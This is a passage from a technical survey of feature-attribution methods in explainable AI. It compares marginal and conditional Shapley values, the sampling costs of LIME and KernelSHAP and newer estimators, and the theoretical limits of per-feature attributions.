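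Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a minimal example of the difference. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores $x_2$. In the data, both features are 0 or both are 1, with equal probability. For the input $(1, 1)$, the average outputs are:

| Features kept | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
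| $x_2$ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only in the third row. If $x_2 = 1$, then $x_1$ must also be 1, so the conditional average rises to 1. The marginal average stays at 0.5 because it includes the impossible input $(0, 1)$. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can join gives marginal attributions of 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. The conditional attributions are 0.25 each, so conditional draws give half the credit to $x_2$, which the model never uses.

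Janzing and colleagues regard this as a plain mistake. They argue that an explanation of a model should show how the output changes when someone changes the inputs. Changing one input leaves the others alone, even if the quantities they represent are related in the world, so the missing features should keep their ordinary distribution. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) also concludes that the conditional approach is causally unsound.

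Frye and colleagues reply that the formula inside a model can be misleading. In the example above, the models $f = x_1$ and $h = x_2$ give the same output for every case that can occur, yet marginal attributions credit only $x_1$ for the first and only $x_2$ for the second. The model $11x_1 - 10x_2$ also gives the same output in those cases, but its marginal attributions would be large and opposite in sign. Conditional attributions are the same for all three models because they depend only on outputs for possible cases. Frye and colleagues also warn that someone can deliberately make an explanation misleading if it relies on unrealistic inputs.

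*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) used a linear model on real data to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional values also credited body mass index, which was not an input, because it is correlated with the inputs. This misdescribes the model's calculation, but crediting unused features could also reveal that a model relies on a protected characteristic through its correlates.

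Chen, Janizek and colleagues conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose, and they tested one case for each. In the first, they set hypothetical loan applicants' highest-ranked features to the average, and using the marginal rankings reduced the predicted risk of default much more. This follows almost directly from the algebra, since a feature's marginal attribution in a linear model is exactly the change caused by setting that feature to its average. In the second, they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes, but this test measures what is true of the data rather than what the model's prediction depends on.

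*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) similarly considers conditional values relevant when the question is which features carry information about the prediction, and treats the unrealistic inputs of marginal sampling as a real drawback in that case. Marginal values are the better choice for faithfulness to the model, since they never credit a feature it does not use. They can still misjudge the others, because their averages include outputs that no real case would produce.

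The choice also affects readers' confidence. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight Shapley variants in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. No variant measurably improved decision accuracy. Compared with no explanation, conditional explanations raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58 per cent, while the 11 per cent rise for marginal ones was within the margin of error. Readers therefore cannot use their own confidence to tell which version is right.

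### Realistic samplers and their errors

Conditional draws require cases that match the kept features, and such cases quickly become scarce as more features are kept. If a table has 10,000 rows and its yes/no columns are independent and balanced, about 10 rows on average match a given combination of ten values, and about 0.01 match a combination of twenty. Exact matches are even rarer for continuous features. The 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues gives the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which hardly anyone shares. Accepting near matches helps, but it requires a definition of similarity and still fails when many features have to match.

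A generative model can produce new cases instead. Frye and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compresses each input into a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. They added a third network that estimates the compressed numbers from the kept features alone. The reconstruction then supplies plausible values for the missing ones. As an alternative, they skipped the sampling and trained a network to predict the black-box model's output directly from partial inputs. They scored each method by the squared difference between the black-box output for the full input and the estimate from the kept features:

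| Data | Features | Marginal draws | Generative sampler | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 10 | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone (shellfish) | 8 | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 13 | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

The score cannot reach zero, because part of an input does not determine the output. Exact matching, which was possible for the drug data, gave 0.0436, so the generative sampler closed only about half of the gap between marginal draws and the best achievable score. On the digits, the generative sampler's error was more than twice that of direct prediction, compared with 1.2 to 1.5 times on the tables. This fits the expectation that realistic sampling gets harder with more features, although the digits differ from the tables in other ways too. Direct prediction needs a new network for every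 black-box model, while a generative sampler can be reused for all models that use the same data.

Errors in the sampler change the attributions. In the two-feature example, suppose the sampler has learned the relation imperfectly and, given $x_2 = 1$, draws $x_1 = 1$ with probability $q$ instead of always. The attribution of the unused feature is then $(q - 0.5)/2$, which is 0.25 for a perfect sampler ($q = 1$), 0.2 for $q = 0.9$ and 0 for a sampler that has learned nothing ($q = 0.5$). The black-box model is the same in each case, so a reader cannot tell from the explanation whether an attribution reflects the model, the data or the sampler. Chen and colleagues note in their survey that a generative model's draws are also hard to check, because each of the exponentially many sets of kept features has its own distribution.

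Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, measured how long it takes to estimate the conditional averages with TabPFN, a network pre-trained on over 100 million synthetic tables that needs no retraining. On an abalone data set with 8 features, TabPFN took about 4 minutes, compared with roughly 12 hours for an autoencoder, and was about 3 per cent more accurate. The times are not directly comparable, because only TabPFN ran on a graphics processor. With 14 features there are 16,384 sets of features to evaluate, and explaining the predictions for 162 people took TabPFN up to three days. These calculations were exact over every set, but with more features, users have to sample the sets as well.

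Their results also separate the effect of related features from the effect of dimension. On the abalone data, where the average correlation was 0.89, treating the features as independent gave eight times the error of the best method. On a wine data set with 11 features and an average correlation of 0.20, it gave about twice the error of a random forest fitted to each set of features. The increase was larger on the abalone data, despite its having fewer features, because those features were more closely related.

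*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy for permutation importance that needs less computation. The method converts each column to a normal distribution, predicts one column from the others, shuffles only the part the prediction leaves unexplained, and converts the result back. The new rows follow the original distribution if a Gaussian copula, a fairly simple model of dependence, describes the data. But the method measures only the information a feature does not share with others. In the two-feature example, $x_2$ predicts $x_1$ perfectly, so nothing is left to shuffle and even the one feature the model uses gets an importance of 0.

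Realistic samples create a similar difficulty for LIME. If every sample satisfies $x_1 = x_2$, the two columns in the surrogate's regression are identical, and any pair of weights that sums to 1 fits the model $f = x_1$ perfectly. A ridge penalty then splits the weight equally, so LIME also gives half the credit to the unused feature. Determining which of two related features a model uses requires samples that break the relation between them, and those samples are unrealistic.

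## How many queries a repeatable explanation needs

With any sampler, attributions vary from run to run because they are computed from a finite number of random draws. Sampling error is the difference between the attributions from $n$ perturbed inputs and those that unlimited perturbed inputs would give, and it shrinks with more queries. More queries do not change the approximation error, which is the mismatch between the black-box model and the best-fitting surrogate.

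KernelSHAP's explanation of the product $x_1x_2$ at $(2, 1)$ has only approximation error. KernelSHAP can query all four on/off copies of the input, so its attributions are the same in every run. But for the copy that keeps only $x_1$, its surrogate outputs 1 and the black-box model outputs 0.

More queries can also make an attribution more repeatable without bringing it closer to the feature's local effect. In the ten-feature credit model described earlier, each of the three decisive features has a local effect of 1, but LIME's attribution for each tends to 0.07 as the number of queries grows. By the usual formula for regression coefficients, the standard deviation of this attribution between runs is about 0.006 with 5,000 copies and 0.0006 with 500,000.

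### The guarantee for tabular LIME

Garreau and von Luxburg proved how many perturbed inputs are enough for tabular LIME. Their theorem assumes that the black-box model's output never exceeds some $C$ in size, that the fit has no penalty and that the explained input lies within the range of the training data. With $p$ bins per feature and kernel width $\nu$, the coefficients then lie within a total distance $\varepsilon$ of their limit, with probability at least $1-\eta$, if

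$$n \;\ge\; \frac{2^{15}\,C^2\,d^7\,p^8\,e^{2/\nu^2}\,\log(8d/\eta)}{c^{4d}\,\varepsilon^2}, \qquad c = \frac1p + \Bigl(1-\frac1p\Bigr)e^{-1/2\nu^2}.$$

(The full theorem also includes a second expression, which matters only when the outputs are tiny.) Halving the permitted error quadruples $n$, as usual in sampling. The unusual factor is $c^{-4d}$. A copy's average weight is $c^d$, so this factor is the inverse of that average weight, raised to the fourth power. With four bins, it takes these values:

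| Kernel width | $c^{-4d}$, 10 features | $c^{-4d}$, 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{0.75d}$ (default) | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 1 | $1.2 \times 10^6$ | $6 \times 10^{60}$ |
| 0.5 | $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ | $4 \times 10^{181}$ |
| close to 0 | $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ | $7 \times 10^{240}$ |

At the default width, the factor levels off at $e^2 \approx 7.4$ because the kernel widens as features are added. At any fixed width, $c$ is a constant below 1, so $c^{-4d}$ grows exponentially in $d$, although Garreau and von Luxburg describe the requirement at widths below 1 as polynomial in $d$.

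The theorem gives a sufficient number of copies, but far fewer can be enough. For ten features, outputs of at most 1 and the default width, the formula gives about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ copies for a total error of 0.1 with 95 per cent probability. In the credit example, 5,000 copies meet that target. For the same reason, the factor $d^7$ does not show that LIME needs 128 times as many queries when the number of features doubles.

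### LIME and GLIME on images

Tan and colleagues derived similar bounds for images divided into $d$ regions. In the main text, they state that on the order of $d^9\,2^{8d}\,e^{8/\sigma^2}$ queries suffice for LIME, and $d^5\,e^{4/\sigma^2}$ for GLIME-Binomial, the variant that draws near copies directly. The proof in their appendix supports a smaller bound for LIME, on the order of $d^5\,2^{4d}\,e^{4/\sigma^2}$. For 20 regions, $2^{8d}$ is about $10^{48}$ and $2^{4d}$ is about $10^{24}$.

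Part of this exponential gap comes from the proof. An average weight can lie anywhere between $2^{-d}$ and 1/2, but one step of the proof replaces it with the lowest possible value, whatever the kernel width. With a very wide kernel, both methods draw practically the same copies and weight them equally, so they need the same number of copies, yet the bound for LIME still contains $2^{4d}$.

With a very narrow kernel, the number of queries LIME needs grows exponentially with the number of regions, though much more slowly than the bound. The fit then depends on copies that are missing exactly one region. If LIME hides each of 20 regions with probability 1/2, a particular copy of this kind appears on average once in $2^{20}$ draws, or about a million. Choosing the copies deliberately would take only 21 queries, one for the original image and one for each copy with a single region hidden.

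GLIME-Binomial's bound also has a large factor, $e^{4/\sigma^2}$, which is about 55 at $\sigma = 1$ and $6 \times 10^{27}$ at $\sigma = 0.25$. Directly sampling copies close to the input removes the exponential dependence on $d$, but a narrow neighbourhood still needs many queries because few copies have anything hidden.

Tan and colleagues also measured repeatability. They explained an image classifier's predictions for 100 ImageNet photographs with ten random seeds each, and compared the 20 highest-ranked regions between runs. At $\sigma = 0.25$, LIME's average Jaccard index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 copies, so two runs shared about 11 of their 20 regions. For an image with 40 regions, two random lists would share about ten and have an index of about 0.33. GLIME needed only 200 to 400 copies for stable results.

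Two details of the set-up limit this comparison. Tan and colleagues set the software's distance to Euclidean, which produces the tiny weights described earlier, so the figure of 0.4 does not carry over to the released image explainer's default distance. Dropping the weights altogether made LIME more stable at narrow widths, which fits that diagnosis. The second detail is the width at which GLIME-Binomial did so well:

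| Kernel width $\sigma$ | GLIME-Binomial, 128 copies | GLIME-Binomial, 1,024 copies | GLIME-Gauss, 128 copies | GLIME-Gauss, 1,024 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.952 | 0.998 | 0.872 | 0.911 |
| 0.5 | 0.596 | 0.772 | 0.875 | 0.912 |
| 1 | 0.533 | 0.725 | 0.883 | 0.915 |
| 5 | 0.493 | 0.661 | 0.865 | 0.910 |

GLIME-Binomial runs agree almost perfectly only at $\sigma = 0.25$, where the sampling formula leaves almost every copy unchanged. A ridge fit to identical copies gives every region the same attribution, and the software may break the ties in the same order in every run. At $\sigma = 1$, where the formula hides 27 per cent of the regions, two runs with 1,024 copies share about 17 of 20. This is a more realistic measure of what on/off sampling achieves with a thousand queries. GLIME-Gauss, which adds slight noise instead of hiding regions, is more repeatable at every width from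 0.5 upwards, but it estimates a different quantity.

### Shapley values without $2^d$ queries

An exact Shapley value averages over every subset of the features. For $d$ features, that takes $2^d$ evaluations, about a million for 20 features and $10^{30}$ for 100. KernelSHAP evaluates only a random sample of subsets and fits its weighted regression to those.

The number of queries KernelSHAP needs depends on the black-box model as well as on $d$. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, point out that if the features' effects add up without interactions, KernelSHAP's estimate is exact once the sampled subsets give the regression a unique solution. For 100 features, 99 suitable subsets are enough, plus the full and empty sets.

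For other models, the choice of subsets matters. KernelSHAP draws them in proportion to their regression weights, which favours very small and very large subsets. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, use leverage scores instead, which measure how much a single row can influence a regression. Calculating $2^d$ scores would defeat the purpose, but they proved that a subset's score depends only on its size. Their method, LeverageSHAP, therefore picks a size between 1 and $d-1$ with equal probability and then a random subset of that size. For a fixed probability of failure, a number of evaluations of order $d\log d + d/\varepsilon$ ensures that the estimate $\tilde\phi$ satisfies

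$$\|\tilde\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \varepsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2.$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of exact Shapley values, and $\gamma$ measures how badly the best weighted sum fits the black-box model's outputs. For a purely additive model, $\gamma$ is 0. A worse fit increases sampling error, so reaching the same precision takes more queries. In Musco and Witter's experiments, the errors of all the regression-based methods grew with $\gamma$.

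LeverageSHAP was tested on tree models for eight data sets. On the data set with the largest errors, with ten evaluations per feature, the average squared error relative to $\|\phi\|^2$ was 0.118 for plain KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the optimised version in the SHAP software library and 0.014 for LeverageSHAP. Even the LeverageSHAP figure corresponds to an error of about 12 per cent of the length of $\phi$. The tested version fixes how many subsets of each size it draws, a change the proof does not strictly cover.

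Later analyses suggest that KernelSHAP's original sampling is not much worse in theory. *Adalina* (2026) finds that an unbiased variant of KernelSHAP needs on the order of $(d\log d)/\varepsilon^2$ evaluations under either sampling scheme, where $\varepsilon$ is now the absolute error. With 100 features, outputs between −1 and 1, a total error of 0.1 and 95 per cent probability, its bound for the original scheme is about 1.4 million evaluations. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) finds that on the order of $d\log^4 d$ evaluations for KernelSHAP and $d\log^2 d$ for LeverageSHAP are enough to control the error beyond the leading term. These counts all grow only slightly faster than $d$, so a large number of features does not by itself make Shapley values impractical to estimate.

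Much of the practical gain comes from a simpler device. Whenever a method evaluates a subset $S$, it also evaluates the complement $S^c$, the features that $S$ leaves out. In Musco and Witter's sample-size experiment, this pairing reduced LeverageSHAP's error by a factor of roughly four or more. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why. Any function of subsets splits into an even part, which is the same for $S$ and $S^c$, and an odd part,

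$$f_{\text{odd}}(S) = \tfrac12\bigl(f(S) - f(S^c)\bigr).$$

Shapley values depend only on the odd part, and each pair of evaluations isolates it exactly. The part of a pairwise interaction that goes beyond single-feature effects is even, so it cancels. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) proved in *PolySHAP* that, given enough subsets, the paired KernelSHAP regression returns the same attributions as one that includes every pairwise interaction.

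A model that sums the products of all 4,950 pairs of 100 features has an odd part with only 100 unknown coefficients, so 100 suitable pairs of subsets, or 200 evaluations, are enough to compute its exact Shapley values. This removes the sampling error, but the weighted sum still leaves out all 4,950 interactions.

Interactions among three features do not cancel, and 101 features have 166,650 possible triples. *PolySHAP* added terms for three-feature interactions to the regression in 15 tasks with 8 to 101 features and up to 20,000 evaluations. The gains were clear on several small tasks but modest from 60 features upwards, where the regression could include only a small share of the triples. OddSHAP, a method from Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, first fits boosted trees to find the few odd-order interactions that matter and includes only those. The table gives its mean squared error as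 a multiple of LeverageSHAP's. Permutation sampling, an older method, adds features one at a time in random order.

| Task | Features | Subsets evaluated | Permutation sampling | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (DistilBERT, a language model) | 14 | 1,440 | 8.1 | 0.60 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 2,281 | 3.4 | 0.13 |
| Health survey | 79 | 5,864 | 5.6 | 0.09 |
| Crime rates | 101 | 11,126 | 3.6 | 0.17 |

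The benchmark tested neural networks on at most 16 features. Measuring the error requires the exact values, which for these networks meant evaluating every subset (65,536 for 16 features). All the larger tasks used tree models, whose structure allows the exact values to be computed without evaluating every subset. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues also found that interactions among five or more features are largely negligible in their tree models but not in their networks. OddSHAP's accuracy on a tree model with 101 features may therefore not carry over to a neural network with as many.

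Evaluating a subset can also take more than one query. For tabular data, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues filled in the missing features from 50 background rows and averaged the outputs, so the 11,126 subsets in the crime task require about 556,000 queries for a single explanation.

### Knowing when to stop

A user who fixes the number of queries in advance does not know whether it was enough. Repeating the run shows how much the explanation varies but multiplies the number of queries. S-LIME, which Zhou, Hooker and Wang introduced in 2021, uses a hypothesis test to determine how many perturbed inputs a stable explanation needs. Tan and colleagues note that this substantially increases computation time.

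Some of those queries are unavoidable for any method that waits until a ranking is certain. Random error shrinks with the square root of $n$, so halving the gap between two attributions quadruples the number of queries needed to tell them apart. If two features matter equally, no number of queries will determine their order. Longer lists of features tend to contain more near-ties.

Bayesian methods report the remaining uncertainty instead. They start with a probability distribution over possible attributions, narrow it with each query, and give an interval for every attribution. Slack and colleagues did this for LIME and KernelSHAP in 2021, and also used the uncertainty to choose further queries. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to Shapley values using a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The method assumes that subsets differing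 in few features give similar outputs, and learns from the data how much each feature matters to that similarity. At each step, it evaluates the pair of complementary subsets predicted to be most informative about the Shapley values.

Rundel and colleagues tested ShapleyOG on 15 tasks with 13 to 111 features and 256 to 8,192 evaluations. On average, it had the lowest error at every budget, and it matched OddSHAP's accuracy with as few as half the evaluations. Other methods did better on some tasks with at most 20 features. Choosing the subsets takes around 15 minutes for the larger tasks at 8,192 evaluations. In their comparison, this extra time was worthwhile once a single evaluation took at least a tenth of a second.

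ShapleyOG's intervals are reliable only if its Gaussian process describes the black-box model reasonably well. Once the Gaussian process's settings are fixed, the width of the intervals depends only on which subsets ShapleyOG has evaluated, so surprising outputs do not widen them. A narrow interval also indicates precision only for the Shapley value as defined, and that definition includes the chosen replacement for missing features.

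### Agreement between runs on a wrong answer

The easiest way to make an explanation repeatable is to remove the randomness. Fixing the random seed makes every run identical, but no more accurate. DLIME, a deterministic variant of LIME, clusters the training data and fits the surrogate to the cluster that best matches the explained input. Tan and colleagues warn that the result may be a poor local approximation.

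Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues measured a similar trade-off with a fractional factorial design, which evaluates a predetermined set of feature subsets and treats all interactions among five or more features as zero. The design's error was about a seventh of OddSHAP's on the tree model for breast cancer, but about 35 times OddSHAP's on DistilBERT, where that assumption fails. They also note that a method that fits a simplified model and reports that model's Shapley values can stay biased even with unlimited queries.

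An exactly calculated Shapley value is the same in every run, but it still depends on what replaces a missing feature. For the product $x_1x_2$, changing the replacement reversed the value's sign.

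## What one weight per feature cannot express

The approximation error comes from the form of the surrogate, so more queries cannot remove it. A weighted sum has one weight per feature, and a model can combine features in ways that such a sum cannot reproduce. The size of the error depends mainly on how many features act together, which may be two in an input of thousands or all ten in an input of ten.

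### Features that only count together

Suppose a model outputs 1 if $k$ particular features are all present and 0 otherwise. To explain an input that has all $k$, a user makes random copies that keep each feature with probability 1/2, as Tan and colleagues describe for image LIME, and weights the copies equally. With unlimited copies, each feature's weight in the best-fitting weighted sum is the average effect of adding that feature to a random copy. Marichal and Mathonet (2012) set out this result for any function of on/off features in *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions*. Adding one of the $k$ features changes the output only if the other $k-1$ are already present, so each of the $k$ weights is $2^{1-k}$.

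An on/off feature has variance 1/4, and the features vary independently, so the variance of the weighted sum is $k \cdot (2^{1-k})^2/4 = k/4^k$. The model outputs 1 with probability $2^{-k}$, so its own variance is $2^{-k}(1-2^{-k}) = (2^k-1)/4^k$. The share of the variance that the surrogate explains is therefore

$$R^2 = \frac{k}{2^k-1}.$$

The share does not depend on the total number of features $d$, because features that the model ignores get a weight of 0. With $k = 2$, it is 67 per cent whether the input has two features or two thousand. With $k = 10$, it is 1 per cent, and the surrogate outputs 0.01 for the explained input, while the model outputs 1.

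The sampler changes these figures considerably:

| Features that must all be present ($k$) | One weight per feature, half kept | Plus a weight for every pair, half kept | One weight per feature, 90% kept | One weight per feature, text LIME's sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 100% | 95% | 75% |
| 3 | 43% | 86% | 90% | 60% |
| 5 | 16% | 48% | 80% | 43% |
| 10 | 1% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 20 | 0.002% | 0.02% | 31% | 14% |

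The column with pairs follows from Marichal and Mathonet's formulas for the best fit of each degree. This model's variance is split equally among all $2^k-1$ non-empty groups of the $k$ features, of which only $k$ are single features and $k(k-1)/2$ are pairs. For $k = 10$, a surrogate needs weights for all groups of up to five features, 637 in total, to explain more than half of the variance. *Faith-Shap* (2022) defines attributions as the best approximation with interactions up to a chosen size. Related methods search for interactions in long prompts.

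If the sampler keeps each feature with probability $q$ instead of 1/2, the share becomes $kq^{k-1}(1-q)/(1-q^k)$, which approaches 100 per cent as $q$ approaches 1. When at most one feature is missing, the output is 1 minus the number of missing features, which a weighted sum can express. Sampling close to the input therefore restores the fit for this kind of model, but as $k$ grows, the sampler must remove each feature less often to keep the fit equally good. If a copy lacks one of the $k$ features on average, the share approaches about 58 per cent as $k$ grows.

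The last column is for a long text with equally weighted copies, where the share is $3/(k+2)$. The share is higher than with coin flips because text LIME's sampler produces more copies that are nearly complete.

### The right features without the rule

A poor fit can still identify the right features. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) derived the weights that text LIME converges to as the number of perturbed copies grows. If the model requires $k$ words to be present, unused words get weights close to 0 in a long text with a wide kernel, and each required word's weight is higher by about $6/((k+1)(k+2))$. The gap is 0.5 for two required words and 0.045 for ten.

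Mardaoui and Garreau tested the formula on a model that outputs 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". In 100 runs of LIME on a review with 35 distinct words, the attributions closely matched those the formula predicted. In a long review, the wide-kernel approximation gives weights of about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the other two words. They consider this satisfactory because the words that decide the prediction stand out.

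However, the weights do not show how those words determine it. If a review contains all three words, deleting any one of them changes nothing, because either "food" or the other two words remain. A reader who takes 0.7 as the effect of deleting "food" from such a review will be wrong.

One weight per feature cannot distinguish a model that requires both of two features from a model that requires at least one. If a linear surrogate is fitted to samples that keep each feature independently with probability 0.5, the weights are 0.5 and 0.5 for both models. Only the intercepts differ, at −0.25 for the first model and 0.25 for the second. Exact Shapley values with absent features set to 0 are also 0.5 and 0.5 for both models. Yet when both features are present, deleting one flips the first model's prediction and leaves the second's unchanged.

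Keeping 90 per cent of the features distinguishes the two models, giving weights of 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. But as the samples get closer to the input, the second model's weights approach 0, although its prediction depends entirely on those two features. This happens because either feature is enough without the other, and small changes never remove both.

Wide sampling can also give a weight of 0 to features that affect the output. If a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is present, adding a feature raises the output as often as it lowers it. Both weights are then 0, and so are both Shapley values for the input that has both features. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples where fixing one feature guarantees the prediction, yet that feature's exact Shapley value is 0. Some of its examples are continuous regression models,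 so the problem extends beyond on/off rules.

### Curved models

For a smooth model, the natural linear surrogate is the tangent. Suppose that the model has the same curvature $c$ in every feature and no interactions. If every feature moves by $t$, the tangent is wrong by

$$\frac{c\,d\,t^2}{2}.$$

To keep the error below $\varepsilon$, the step $t$ in each of the $d$ features must stay below $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/(cd)}$, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$. The total Euclidean distance is $t\sqrt d$, so its limit, $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/c}$, does not depend on $d$.

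With interactions, the total distance shrinks too. A model that sums the products of all pairs of features has $d(d-1)/2$ products, and each adds $t^2$ to the error when every feature moves by $t$. For a permitted error of 0.01 and $c = 1$, the limits are:

| Features | Step per feature, no interactions | Total distance, no interactions | Step per feature, all pairs interact | Total distance, all pairs interact |
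|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.14 | 0.0014 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 0.0014 | 0.14 | 0.000014 | 0.0014 |

These limits assume that all features move in the same direction. Under random noise, the errors from different pairs partly cancel. With 100 features and all pairs interacting, noise of 0.1 per feature gave a typical error of 0.70, compared with 49.5 when every feature rises by 0.1.

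The surrogate uses a straight line for each feature. Replacing each line with a suitable curve would match the model without interactions perfectly, but matching the interacting model requires terms that combine features.

On/off surrogates do not estimate the tangent. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that, for smooth models, image LIME's attributions resemble integrated gradients summed over each region. That method averages the model's slopes along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input. If the slope changes along that line, the average can differ from the slope at the input.

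### Adding up the errors over every subset

You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, measure what a list of attributions misses by checking it against every subset of the features. Let $x_S$ be the input with only the features in $S$ kept, and $x_{\neg S}$ the input with those features removed, where a missing feature is set to 0. For attributions $\alpha_i$, the insertion and deletion errors are

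$$\Bigl|f(x_S) - f(0) - \sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i\Bigr| \quad\text{and}\quad \Bigl|f(x) - f(x_{\neg S}) - \sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i\Bigr|.$$

The total error adds these up over all $2^d$ subsets. For deletion, You et al. examine the product of all $d$ features. A single product is too easy a test for insertion, because attributions of 0 for every feature give a total error of at most 1. For insertion they therefore divide the features into three equal sets and add two overlapping products, one of all features in the first and second sets and one of all features in the second and third.

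You et al. prove that, for both models, the solution of a linear program is a lower bound on the total error of any list of attributions. The theorems do not establish how fast the bound grows. They computed it for 2 to 20 features and fitted exponential curves, which grow by a factor of about 1.94 per added feature for deletion and 1.22 for insertion. They conjecture that the exponential growth continues.

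In the deletion case, all the features are interchangeable, so at least one optimal list gives them equal attributions. When the number of features $d$ is even, an attribution of $2/d$ for each is optimal, and the total error is $\binom{d}{d/2} - 1$, or 251 for ten features and 184,755 for twenty. As $d$ grows, the error comes closer to doubling with each added feature.

In the insertion case, once there are at least 12 features, no list of attributions has a lower total error than a list of zeros. Any non-zero attribution adds error on most of the $2^d$ subsets and can reduce it only on the few where a product equals 1. The smallest total error is therefore $2 \cdot 2^{d/3}$, which grows 1.26-fold with each added feature. At 12 features it is 32, while the fitted curve gives 46, so the fit is rough.

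The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so the average error per subset falls for both insertion and deletion. For insertion, it is already below 0.01 at 12 features. For deletion, it is about 0.25 at 10 features, 0.18 at 20 and 0.08 at 100. This does not mean that the explanations improve. With 100 features, the best list for deletion gives each feature 0.02, although deleting any one feature lowers the output by 1. The list does well on average because a typical subset contains about half the features, and their attributions add up to about 1. The average therefore mostly reflects large changes, while the list fails on the small changes that a local explanation is supposed to describe.

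You et al. conclude that models with one contribution per feature are fundamentally unable to model high-dimensional data. Their proofs support a narrower claim, because in both test models the number of features that interact together grows with the total number of features. The proofs don't cover a model with 1,000 features that interact only in pairs. You et al. also describe the result as a limit for correlated features, but the proofs concern products inside the model and don't involve the distribution of the data.

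Assigning contributions to groups of features can eliminate the error. For the two overlapping products, one group contains the first two sets and another contains the last two. Each group has a contribution of 1, which counts only if all its features are present. The insertion error is then 0 for every subset. More generally, You and colleagues prove that $m$ groups can achieve zero insertion and deletion error on any polynomial whose terms involve $m$ different groups of features.

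Marichal and Mathonet point out that every function of on/off features can be written as a polynomial whose terms each correspond to a group of features, so suitable groups always exist. But a function can need many of them. A rule that fires when all of ten features are present needs one group, while a rule that fires when any of the ten is present needs 1,023.

### Attributions that do not determine local behaviour

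A user may accept a poor overall fit and only want to know whether raising one feature would raise the output. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that the large class of methods that are both complete and linear cannot guarantee an answer. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over a baseline set of inputs. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. LIME's attributions need not add up to any particular value, so the theorem does not apply to it.

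Suppose that a model has a single feature, the baseline values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the explained value is 0.1. Completeness alone fixes the attribution as $f(0.1)$ minus the average output. A model could output 0 for every value near 0.1 and drop far enough elsewhere to make its average −1. Its attribution would be 1, although small changes to the input don't affect the output. Another model could rise steeply near 0.1 while its average output equals $f(0.1)$, and its attribution would be 0. Changing a model's outputs far from the input can thus produce any attribution without changing its behaviour near the input. Linearity extends this result to inputs with more features, because the model can ignore the others.

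Bilodeau and colleagues express the result as a test. A user sees only the attribution and has to decide which of two local behaviours the model has, for example rising or falling. Whatever decision rule the user adopts, its guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two behaviours add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The proof needs two assumptions:

- The baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood of interest, whether near or far. A single training example there is enough.
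- The possible models include functions that behave as specified near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks satisfy this.

The theorem does not depend on the number of features, so it does not support the claim that attributions fail because of high dimension. It is also a worst-case result, so training may rarely produce the troublesome models. Bilodeau and colleagues respond with an average-case result for a simple family of one-feature models, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. Under a condition on the baseline, the attribution at $x = 1$ has the opposite sign from the model's slope in a quarter to a half of cases.

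They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. They used each explanation method to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

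The tables and images differed in their data and network types as well as in dimension, so the contrast between them may not be an effect of dimension. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tables were simpler. LIME's results on images have a further cause. Each pixel was treated as a feature, and the surrogate was fitted to only 100 perturbed inputs. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so the regression had far fewer samples than weights. The shortage of samples cannot be the whole explanation, because the exact gradients, which need no sampling, did no better on images.

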